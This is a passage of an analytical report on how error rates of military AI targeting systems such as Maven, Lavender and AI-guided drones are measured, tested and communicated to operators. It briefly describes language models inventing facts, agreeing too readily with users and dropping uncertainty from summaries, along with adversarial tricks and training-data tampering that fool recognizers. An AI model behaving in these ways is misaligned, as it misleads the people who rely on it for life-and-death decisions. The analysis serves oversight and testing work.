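A score can also overstate the chance that an object is a target if targets are rarer in the field than in testing, even when the objects look the same. If half the objects in the test images were targets, and 90 percent of the objects that scored 0.9 were targets, then a target was nine times as likely as a non-target to get that score. In an area where only one object in 28 is a target, there are 27 non-targets for each target, so the odds that an object scoring 0.9 is a target are 9 to 27, a 25 percent chance.

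Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate in the field, but they rarely know it in war. They can also reduce general overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax, a method called temperature scaling. They choose the constant that makes scores match accuracy on a set of labeled images. Dividing by 2 would lower the tank's score in the earlier example from 0.90 to 0.68 and leave its label unchanged. But the constant works only for conditions like those in the labeled images. A program calibrated perfectly on oblique views of missiles could still give wrong labels scores of 0.9 on overhead views.

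### Where the errors come from

**Conditions absent from training.** Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, nominates targets. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's early training images came mostly from the war in Afghanistan. When American analysts tried to track refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia invaded, Maven was of little use until developers added satellite images of the country. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a book about Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says the algorithms also struggled with snow. A single algorithm could need 10,000 accurately labeled images. The Pentagon cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

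Images for training target recognition software are hard to get. Carmakers can photograph pedestrians from every side, Defense One notes, but few people can do that with a Russian or Chinese missile. Armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery but almost nothing from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images based on real ones, though these can repeat the gaps and errors of the originals. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) contrasts this shortage with the latest dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, which contains more than 500,000 hours of driving. Most of Waymo's cars also work in places the company has already recorded.

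Target recognition software can rely on the background of a photograph as well as on the vehicle. If most training photographs of missile launchers show them on concrete, the model will learn to use concrete to predict the label. It may then give a low launcher score to a launcher in a wood and a high one to a fuel truck parked on concrete. Test photographs from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because they also show launchers on concrete. Developers can check for it by pasting one vehicle into different scenes and seeing whether its score changes.

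A similar problem can arise with data other than pictures. Gospel, an Israeli program that nominates buildings and other sites for attack, reportedly had data only on targets, because analysts had discarded intelligence about the sites they rejected. Without rejected sites to learn from, software has little basis for distinguishing a militant's house from a neighbor's.

**Rare and look-alike objects.** Training reduces a recognizer's average error across its training images, so rare objects have little influence on what it learns. If one training image in 1,000 shows an ambulance, a recognizer that calls every ambulance a truck loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Look-alikes are a problem even when they are common. Maven's algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A crew needs to know whether such a tank can still fight, and the label "tank" does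 not show this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, making that judgment or telling combatants from noncombatants requires more sophisticated models than drones usually carry.

Correct labels can also mislead. The Ukrainian recognition kit ZIR has separate labels for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Soldiers also travel in civilian cars and minivans, so "minivan" may be an accurate label for a vehicle carrying soldiers or one carrying a family.

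**Camouflage and decoys.** The enemy will also try to cause errors. Both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and the Carnegie Endowment recalls that US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Some tricks exploit weaknesses that people don't share. Americans for Responsible Innovation cite research in which pieces of tape on a stop sign caused a recognizer to label it a speed limit sign. An enemy who can tamper with training data could introduce errors before anyone fields the weapon.

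CSIS claims that AI recognition can defeat decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists them among the main difficulties and finds that models need constant retraining to keep up. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged" (article carried by Air Force Times, March 2026). This is one manufacturer's estimate, but Matviyuk sells drones with automatic targeting and had little reason to understate what they can do.

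Adding other sensors, such as thermal cameras, may help, since an inflatable tank has no warm engine. Jatho and Kroll consider it an open question whether adding sensors makes the software harder to fool overall. Each added sensor makes a decoy harder to build but also gives the enemy another input to manipulate.

**Degraded sensors.** People cope far better than software with dirt or rain on a lens, electrical noise and missing parts of an image, according to Jatho and Kroll. Training on one kind of distortion can bring software up to human level on that kind, but the gain doesn't carry over to others. In an interview with Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson described American trials of recognition software on small uncrewed boats, where ocean spray on the lens could sometimes stop the algorithm from tracking a ship.

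Recognition software on small drones is further limited because it must run on cheap, light computers. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the best detectors that fit on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. That figure cannot be converted into a number of false alarms, but it means that a demonstration on a powerful computer may overstate how well the software performs on a drone. Many drones in Ukraine also send their pilots poor analog video, and some units degrade the picture further to avoid detection. An operator watching that video may be unable to check the software's label by eye.

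Ukrainian engineers often retrain their target-recognition models as the enemy's equipment and disguises change. Retraining alters weights that affect many labels, so correcting one error can cause another. Researchers call this a "seesaw effect", according to the Carnegie Endowment. In one case, training self-driving cars on crash data made them swerve so hard that they crashed more often. An update that teaches a drone to ignore burnt-out tanks could likewise make it miss working tanks covered in soot. An error rate therefore applies to only one version of the software, and an operator who learned the rate for the previous version may have an outdated figure.

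### Maven and human analysts

The best-known comparison of recognition software with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Maven. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) says that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* applies the 84 and 60 percent figures to "objects" in general and describes the people as analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Air Force Times reports that Maven fell "below 30%" in bad weather or poor visibility and calls the figures Pentagon data. Readers of the three accounts could therefore reach different conclusions about what the testers counted and under what conditions.

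The figures seem to be the share of real objects that Maven or the analysts identified correctly. If so, Maven missed or mislabeled about 40 of every 100 tanks. The figures don't show how often it labeled something else a tank, so the chance that a "tank" label is correct is unknown. York also gives no human score for snow, so the gap there could be wider or narrower than in clear weather. Nor does York give the number of images, so readers can't judge how much of the results was due to chance.

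*Trajectory Magazine*'s "Operationalizing Project Maven" relays a report that a week into Maven's first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. This is higher than the 2024 figure, but the two tests covered different objects in different places, so the difference is not evidence that Maven got worse.

A high score also did not guarantee that the software was useful. Manson told Hendrix that at one early site, in Somalia, analysts soon stopped using the algorithms because the boxes flickered on and off. The software judged each frame of video separately. At 30 frames a second, a recognizer that detects a person in 80 percent of frames will miss the person in about six frames every second. The software later detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, which won over some skeptics, but Manson still called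 the software "extremely shonky" for years afterward.

All these figures are now old. Developers have had more than two years since the Bloomberg report to retrain the software, and no newer accuracy figure appears to be public. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the head of the agency that runs much of Maven said continuous work on its accuracy had helped to meet growing demand, but gave no accuracy figure.

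### Lavender and the definition of an error

Testers can usually find out whether a vehicle is a tank, but it is often harder to establish whether a person is a combatant, and people may disagree about the definition of a combatant. Lavender, an Israeli program that nominates people as targets, is the main public example. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, using accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants.

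Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a passage saying that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. The army did so knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, and that it occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. One officer said that people often spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was male before authorizing a bombing.

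According to the officers, the 10 percent figure came from checking a sample of the people on the list. This would make it an estimate of predictive value, the figure most relevant to someone approving a name. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 men were on the list by mistake. It does not cover militants the software missed. It might not hold for later lists if the army lowered the score needed for inclusion or if people's habits changed during the war, as they do when families flee and share phones.

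The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. In a hypothetical list of 100 marked men, 70 are fighters, 20 have a looser tie to an armed group and 10 have no tie. The error rate is 10 percent if the loosely connected men count as correct and 30 percent if only the fighters do. The definition also affects training, because the recognizer can only learn the one people used to label its training data.

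A 20-second check that the target is male would catch very few of these errors. It would remove women the software had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from a man with the same name or a similar pattern of phone calls.

The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot examine the sample they described. But the army was partly describing its rules, and the officers were describing what people did under pressure to find more targets, so the rules could have required independent checks that reviewers did not have time to make.

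### AI-guided drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine are not autonomous weapons by this report's definition. A pilot finds a target on video and locks onto it, and software steers the last part of the flight. Jamming near the target matters much less during that part because the drone no longer needs instructions. CSIS found in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and the Carnegie Endowment reported in August 2026 that every uncrewed system still needed at least one human pilot.

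The published success rates measure different things. CSIS drew its figures from dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, gives the Russian figure, which is for a long-range attack drone called the Lancet.

| Figure | What it measures | What the software does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Missions by small drones flown by hand | Nothing near the target | CSIS, 2025 |
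| About 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Strikes that succeed, within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point | Steers to a target the pilot has chosen | CSIS, 2025 |
| 77.7% | Lancet hits, as claimed by Russia by mid-2024 | Uncertain | *Constraint Breeds Lethality* |
| Less than half | Targets captured by automatic targeting | Finds the target | Air Force Times, 2026 |

CSIS says AI guidance makes success three to four times more likely, but this uses the lower starting rate. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Interviewees may also have calculated success rates from different totals, such as launches or locks. If 100 drones take off, 60 get close enough to lock on and 45 hit, the success rate is 45 percent per launch and 75 percent per lock. The Carnegie Endowment was still citing the CSIS range in August 2026, which suggests no better estimate had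 been published.

Operators also learn little about recognition errors from these rates. If a pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one and locks onto it, accurate guidance will make the mistake more deadly, and the strike will count as a hit. The tracker follows a patch of the image, so it may also jump to a similar object when the target passes behind a tree. The table gives no rate for hits on the wrong object. Matviyuk said that, to protect civilians, Aero Center leaves the command for the final strike to the operator.

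Russia's claim for the Lancet is weak evidence for AI guidance. In early 2024 Breaking Defense reported on an independent analysis which suggested that Russia had switched off the Lancet's AI guidance. According to the analysis, neither side's AI-assisted drones had made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Russia may have turned the function back on before it made the claim, but human operators could also have guided many of the hits. AI guidance has improved since, although in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that both Russia and Ukraine were still struggling to develop and use drones with machine vision. In August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

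Other failures had less to do with recognition. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its older X2 drone failed in Ukraine largely because it used fixed radio frequencies that Russia could jam. Manson told Hendrix that American attempts to put Maven's algorithms on drones for a possible war with China also went badly. Besides the trouble with spray, the algorithms were difficult to install on the manufacturers' boats and aircraft, and the manufacturers preferred their own recognition software, which Manson understood had been trained on much less data. A low success rate in a trial therefore doesn't measure the recognizer's error rate, because any of these problems could have lowered it.

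### What language models add

Maven now also includes language models, which work mainly with text. According to Air Force Times, it uses Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. The Carnegie Endowment cites an official who said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. US forces used the version with Claude in the 2026 Iran campaign.

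The new errors differ in kind from a wrong label on a tank. An essay on the website Ubiratã Online lists inventing facts with confidence, agreeing too readily with the user, and making small but important mistakes of detail that a supervisor may miss. A summary can lose the uncertainty in its sources, so "possible launcher, score 0.6" becomes "launcher". The model may then rank the site highly because launchers are important. An operator who reads only the ranking will not know that it depends on a doubtful image.

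Errors also build up as information passes from one stage to the next. If the label is right 90 percent of the time, the building's record is up to date 95 percent of the time and the summary is faithful 98 percent of the time, all three will be right about 84 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A legal justification that the model drafts from the same record is not an independent check. If the building has become a clinic but the record still lists a headquarters, the justification will be about a headquarters. A language model could help if instructed to look for newer evidence that the building had changed use.

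An error rate for ranking targets is difficult to define. Testers can check the label "tank" against the object in a photograph, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a bridge matters more than a radar. Testers can measure narrower problems, such as how often the model invents a fact, omits a warning or changes its ranking when someone rewords the question. No such figures appear to have been published for Maven.

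Tests of other military AI have revealed some errors but produced few figures on how often they occur. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI produced invented outputs in Air Force trials. In another exercise, AI tools produced 10 plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that some of the AI plans would not have worked. If checking each plan took five minutes, checking all 10 would take 50 minutes, and the planner would lose most of the time saved unless they skipped the checks.

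The same problem is much larger at Maven's scale, where spending 10 minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Spending 20 seconds on each, the time reported for Lavender, would take 28 hours, or four people. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process before a commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Even if language models made no errors, faster processing would leave reviewers less time to catch the recognizer's errors.

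## How a failure probability is measured and how far it can be trusted

To estimate a failure probability, testers run trials, establish what really happened in each one, count the failures and calculate the probability from that count. Whether the estimate holds for an operator in combat depends mostly on how closely the trials resembled that combat, which the calculation does not measure.

### From a count to an upper bound

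Testers first have to define a trial and a failure. Suppose they want to know how often a drone's software labels a civilian vehicle a target. One trial might be one civilian vehicle driving once through the camera's view, and a failure would be a "target" label at any point in the pass. The testers know the vehicle is civilian because they supplied it. A ten-second pass filmed at 30 frames a second produces 300 images, but they all show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle, so they are much closer to one trial than to 300. Measuring how often the software misses military vehicles requires a separate series of trials with those vehicles.

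Suppose the software gets through n trials without a failure. Its failure probability, p, could still be above zero. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

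| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

About 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 support "below 0.1 percent". The exact number needed for "below 1 percent" is 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two. Software that meets the 1 percent limit can easily fail the 299-trial test. If its true failure probability is 0.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A program manager who budgets for exactly 299 trials will probably have to pay for more.

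The "95 percent" means that if testers used this method on many weapons, the bound would be too low for no more than about 5 percent of them. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that this particular weapon's failure probability is below the bound. To calculate that chance, testers would also need to assume how likely various failure probabilities were before the test.

### Two wrong engagements in eleven

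When some trials do fail, testers usually give a range for the failure rate. In 2003 Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent. The exact 95 percent range for the true rate runs from 2.3 to 51.8 percent. If the true rate were 2.3 percent, two or more wrong engagements in eleven would have only a 2.5 percent chance of happening. If it were 51.8 percent, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. The results are therefore consistent with an error rate anywhere from about one engagement in 50 to one in two.

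Even this wide range understates the uncertainty. It is valid only if the eleven engagements were independent trials under constant conditions, but commanders changed the firing procedure after the first shootdown.

The 18 percent figure is the share of Patriot's eleven engagements that were errors, not the chance that its software mislabels a track. The engagements include only cases in which a missile was launched, so they leave out all the friendly tracks that the software labeled correctly and any that it mislabeled without a launch. The share also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. With 90 correct engagements instead of nine, the same two errors would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 percent. To measure the rate per track, the Army would have needed a record of every track, its label and its true identity.

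The Army's tests before the war were far too small to measure how rare such shootdowns would be. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that these tests included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. If there were 500 simulated flights and the software labeled every aircraft correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.6 percent, which allows for about 245 mislabeled aircraft in the war's 41,000 friendly sorties. Patriot shot down one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, and the Army would have needed about 61,000 test flights without an error to show that the rate was no higher than that.

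Razin and Alexander point out that many of the aircraft in the war had features that were absent from the tests, so more flights of the same kind might not have helped. But a test that is far too small to measure how often a failure happens can still reveal that it happens, and these tests had revealed the misclassifications that Hawley described.

### Why the textbook method breaks down

The 3/n rule assumes that testers draw independent trials at random from the conditions the weapon will face, and that the failure probability stays constant. Weapon tests seldom come close to meeting these assumptions.

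Live trials are expensive. Some systems are too dangerous to test live but too difficult to simulate credibly, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon.

The number of possible conditions is a bigger problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather factors alone, including humidity, wind and the angle of the sun. It adds terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face "billions to trillions of combinations". Twenty factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and 300 failure-free trials of each would total just over a trillion.

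For many older weapons, testers could use physics to predict performance in conditions they had not tested. If a missile reaches targets at 10 and 30 kilometers, its aerodynamics give good reason to expect that it will reach one at 20. Testers may have no such model for a machine-learned recognizer. It might identify a truck in light rain and in heavy rain but fail in moderate rain at sunset, for reasons nobody can see. Porter and colleagues want testers to find out how a system makes its decisions, because they cannot draw conclusions about untested situations if the system is a black box. They also report that manufacturers' trade-secret claims had already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems worked.

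An enemy also deliberately chooses conditions in which the software is more likely to fail. For example, a recognizer might miss 1 percent of ordinary vehicles and 60 percent of those with a certain camouflage pattern. If 1 percent of the vehicles in the test have the pattern, the measured miss rate is 1.6 percent. If the enemy discovers the weakness and paints half its vehicles with the pattern, the rate rises to 30.5 percent. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary can find such a weakness and how quickly developers can counter it. In a long war, these measurements are probably more useful than a fixed failure rate, but they are hard to make before the war starts.

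Errors also tend to repeat under the same conditions. If testers run 30 trials at each of ten places, and the software always gives the same answer at the same place, they have ten trials' worth of evidence, not 300. The upper bound on the failure probability after a run with no failures is then 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Errors repeat in the field too, because every drone of one model carries the same program. If one drone misidentifies an unusual farm vehicle, the others probably will too. A failure probability of 1 percent per engagement could therefore mean an occasional wrong engagement, or months without any followed by dozens in a single afternoon.

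### What an update does to old results

An error rate applies to only one version of the software, so frequent updates soon make it outdated. The Department of Defense notes that updates may come weekly or even daily. At that pace, if a full set of live trials takes two months, testers will never finish measuring a version before it is replaced.

Testers can still reuse some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same recorded scenes, a form of regression testing. If the two versions give the same output in all of 3,000 scenes, the 3/n rule implies that they would differ in at most about 0.1 percent of similar scenes. The new version's error rate in such scenes can therefore be at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. This is a strong result, and getting it takes only some computing time. But it covers only scenes like the recorded ones, and if developers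 keep adjusting the software until it passes, those scenes gradually become training data. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to keep test data separate and to refresh it regularly.

A lower total can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version failed in 30 of the 3,000 scenes and the new one fails in 20. Of those 20, 15 might be scenes that the old version handled correctly. Operators who had learned to distrust the software in snow would then face errors in other conditions.

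The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires new testing after a weapon is changed. Under the testing rules reproduced in the Department of Defense guidebook, testers must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features and must identify any new operating states. The operational test office directs additional testing of each new or revised state, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. Both requirements make sense, but they are in tension because each reprogramming makes the last test results less reliable.

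One way to reduce the burden of retesting is to isolate safety-critical code from the rest, so that a change to a minor function needs only a short test. This works well for software such as flight control but helps much less with a recognizer, because retraining can improve its performance on some inputs while worsening it on others. A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be even harder to test. The Department of Defense says such systems are not yet widespread and warns that their test results would describe them only at the time of the test. They might even lose most of their original training.

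### What testers do instead

**Breaking results down by condition.** Testers can choose their trials so that each one adds as much information as possible, a method statisticians call design of experiments. A few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pairing of settings from any two of the twenty factors above. They can reveal a failure caused by fog together with low sun, but may miss one that also requires a wet road. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) recommends reporting accuracy for each subgroup and comparing test data with data from the expected conditions of use.

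Smaller groups mean wider ranges, though. Suppose software fails 3 times in 300 trials, 50 in each of six conditions, and all three failures happen in towns at dusk. The overall failure rate is 1 percent, with a range of 0.2 to 2.9 percent. In towns at dusk it is 6 percent, with a range of about 1 to 17 percent. For each of the other five conditions, the testers can only say that the rate is below about 6 percent. If all six conditions were equally risky, three failures would still fall in a single condition about 3 percent of the time. The sensible response is to run more trials in towns at dusk, which takes far fewer trials than adding more in every condition.

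Simulation can test a weapon's software in far more situations than any test range can, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense describes simulations that run faster than real time and cover trillions of scenarios. Some weapon software works only in real time, which removes much of this advantage.

A simulated failure rate can look far more precise than it is. With 100 failures in a million simulated runs, the 95 percent range is 0.008 to 0.012 percent, but that range applies only to the simulated world. If 30 live trials then produce no failures, that result is consistent with the simulation, but also with a true failure rate of 9 percent. Live trials are better for checking quantities that vary from run to run, such as the distance at which the software first detects a vehicle. The Department of Defense wants testers to compare the spread of such results as well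 as the average. Agreement on these quantities makes the simulation more believable, but it's weak evidence about rare errors, which may come from details the simulation leaves out.

**Searching for the worst cases.** Testers can also search for failures directly. Some programs look for points where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behavior, and human testers can play the enemy. Hazard analysis on paper can help before anything flies. The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory safety processes, a team examined how the controls and the people interacted and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures.

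These methods find problems that random trials would probably miss, but they don't produce a failure rate. If a search program finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the failure probability is not 4 percent, because the program steered the runs toward failures. The list of failures could still help an operator, since it describes when to be careful.

**Combining evidence.** Bayesian methods start from a belief about the failure probability and update it as results arrive. Suppose simulations suggest a failure rate of 1 percent, and testers choose to treat them as equivalent to 100 live trials with one failure. They then run 50 live trials and see two failures. The combined estimate is 3 failures in 150, or 2 percent, while the live trials alone would give 4 percent.

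The estimate depends heavily on how much weight testers give the simulations. It is 3.5 percent if they treat the simulations as equivalent to 10 live trials, and 1.1 percent if they treat them as equivalent to 1,000. No formula determines the right weight. Bayesian methods are still a good choice when live trials are scarce, because leaving out the simulations would discard relevant evidence, but a report should include the estimate under several weights. Otherwise a manufacturer's optimistic simulation could outweigh a worrying live test without anyone noticing.

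Testers can also plot failures over time to see whether a weapon is improving. These growth curves can help predict when it will be reliable enough, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that most of the models behind them don't account for changes in environment. A weapon that improves steadily in the Nevada desert may therefore fail more often than the curve predicted in a European winter.

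**Monitoring after fielding.** Real use provides the conditions that tests lack. Porter and colleagues recommend building data recorders into weapons and introducing their functions gradually. A weapon would first perform only its least risky function, under supervision, while its software recorded what it would have done with riskier ones. Testers would use these records to decide whether to allow more functions. This is probably the best way to collect thousands of realistic trials without firing thousands of dangerous shots. It would have suited Patriot, which could have tracked and labeled friendly aircraft throughout years of peacetime exercises.

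Error rates are hard to measure in war because it is difficult to find out what a weapon hit. If a weapon makes 100 engagements, and investigators can establish what it hit in 40 of them and find that two were wrong, the total number of wrong engagements could be anything from 2 to 62. The unknown cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones, because investigators can more easily reach sites on friendly territory. A civilian car that the software labeled as military may also be recorded as a destroyed military vehicle.

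### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The September 2025 guidebook combines most of these methods into one process. The Department of Defense wants testers involved from the time officials write the requirements, so that the requirements are specific enough to test. Testing then starts with a single component, such as a target detector and its camera, and moves on to groups of components and finally the whole weapon. At every stage, testers alternate between large batches of cheap simulated runs and a few accurate, expensive trials. If the results differ, they correct the simulation and run it again. They do little testing in conditions where they already know the software will fail or easily succeed.

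For AI components, the guidebook recommends measures such as accuracy, precision, recall and processing delay, but not score calibration. Precision is the same as predictive value, and recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. These measures are useful, though a precision figure holds only for the base rate in the test. The guidebook's sections on statistics and on AI measures prescribe no sample size, confidence level or maximum error rate. Programs are supposed to set their own acceptable limits before fielding. This flexibility is reasonable in a document that covers everything from undersea vehicles to aircraft, but it also lets a program choose a limit that is easy to meet.

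The Department of Defense says that developers need less evidence to have a weapon certified if they install a validated runtime assurance monitor, a separate program that intervenes if the weapon's software is about to break a safety rule. This is sound for rules the monitor can check by itself, such as whether an aim point lies inside a no-fire area. It is much less convincing for target recognition, because a monitor that depends on the same recognizer will accept a civilian van that the recognizer has mistaken for a military one.

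In its guidebook, the Department of Defense expects testing to establish when a system works, when it doesn't and when its performance is uncertain. It recommends an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, partly so that operators understand the system's limits. It also notes the benefits of telling users about risk tolerances and acceptable behavior, and advises testers to report performance trends regularly to "relevant stakeholders". The Department clearly wants users to understand the weapon, but none of these passages requires anyone to give operators an error rate, the range around it or the number of trials behind it. A program could follow them all and give its operators only a general warning about bad weather.

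The guidebook's scope also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", a category that would include target-nominating software such as Maven. It refers testers to a companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems for questions specific to AI.

Developmental testing mainly gives feedback on a design before production or deployment. The government conducts operational testing under realistic conditions before full-rate production. The Department of Defense considers operational tests among the most accurate, but too slow and expensive to cover many circumstances. Their results are therefore likely to be closer to what an operator will experience, but with wider uncertainty ranges.

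The two kinds of testing also differ in how much the rules require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the Pentagon's policies are binding but its test guidance generally is not. Directive 3000.09, a policy, requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous weapons. It also requires monitoring for changes in the design or environment that call for more tests, to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements. The testing rules excerpted in the guidebook do not define that confidence as a number or require reporting an error rate to operators, and are no more specific on these points than the guidance.

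GAO found that the rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect practices such as repeated testing, early involvement of testers and continuing feedback from users, all of which the guidebook relies on. A program manager who is short of time can skip much of the guidebook's advice without breaking a rule. In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered a reduction in test oversight.

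### What testers can defensibly state

Testers can rarely justify a single failure probability for a weapon, but they can often justify a narrower statement about the conditions they tested. For a hypothetical drone, the statement might read: "In live trials in June 2026, version 7 of the software classified 3 of 300 civilian vehicles as targets. The trials were by day, in open country, without jamming. The 95 percent range for the error rate is 0.2 to 2.9 percent per vehicle. We have not tested towns, dusk or snow."

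The range accounts for chance, provided the 300 vehicles were separate trials. It does not account for differences between the test and the battlefield, which could easily matter more. The list of conditions is meant to help with this, but it is also imperfect. Larwood and colleagues describe it as an open research question how to check whether such a list captures the conditions a system will face. The entry for a town at dusk should be "unknown". Testers might add an expert's estimate, but they should label it as one and not mix it with the measured rate.

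Readers can use the date and version to judge when to stop relying on the figure. The figure needs review whenever the recognizer is updated, the enemy changes its camouflage or the weapon moves to a new region. Patriot's range of 2 to 52 percent, for example, applies to the software, rules and threats of spring 2003. A Patriot crew in 2026 could not rely even on that range, because it has different software and faces different missiles.

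## What operators are told, and what keeps error rates from them

An error figure that testers can defend, such as "3 wrong labels among 300 civilian vehicles, by day, in open country", still has to reach the operator. No public document appears to show that the crew of a current autonomous weapon has received one. American policy requires tests for errors and training in a weapon's limitations, but does not require anyone to tell operators a failure probability.

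### What the public record shows

In the best-documented cases, warnings were vague or never arrived. The message to Patriot users before the Dhahran attack did not specify how many hours of continuous running were too many. Patriot crews in 2003 did not know that the software could mistake aircraft for missiles, and the watch on Gettysburg did not know that the ship's identification system was failing. But these cases are public because investigators wrote about what went wrong. A crew that received a good warning and held its fire would probably leave no public record, so these cases can't show how common bad warnings are.

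Lavender is the closest known example of a system whose users knew its error rate. Israeli officers told a journalist that Lavender's list was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, so at least some people working with it knew the figure. It is not known whether everyone who approved names knew it, or whether they learned it before or after approving them.

Some recognition software displays a confidence score beside each object. For most fielded weapons, outsiders don't know whether operators see such a score or whether anyone has checked it against real outcomes. The crews may have detailed classified error figures or none at all. Outsiders often don't even know which weapons have gone through the Pentagon's special review of autonomous weapons. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed that review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on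 lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior official said the process had started but declined to discuss it because "it's not unclassified". Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that another official would not comment on individual weapons at a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

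### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It defines a failure as any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". Possible causes include coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unexpected situations on the battlefield. By this definition, a weapon has failed if its software labels a combine harvester a tank, even if the code ran as written.

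The directive requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which it explains as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no number for "acceptable". This wording emphasizes false alarms. Patriot's inability to engage the Scud at Dhahran, for example, would count as a failure but not as an unintended engagement. The under secretary for research and engineering also oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so someone in the department should be setting limits that testers could compare with a measured failure probability. No clause requires anyone to tell operators the limits or the measurements.

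The directive requires displays that help operators make informed decisions about engagements. They must be easy for a trained person to understand, provide "transparent feedback on system status" and come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Feedback on status would have helped the watch on Gettysburg by showing that identification equipment was down, but it would not show how often working equipment mislabels a track.

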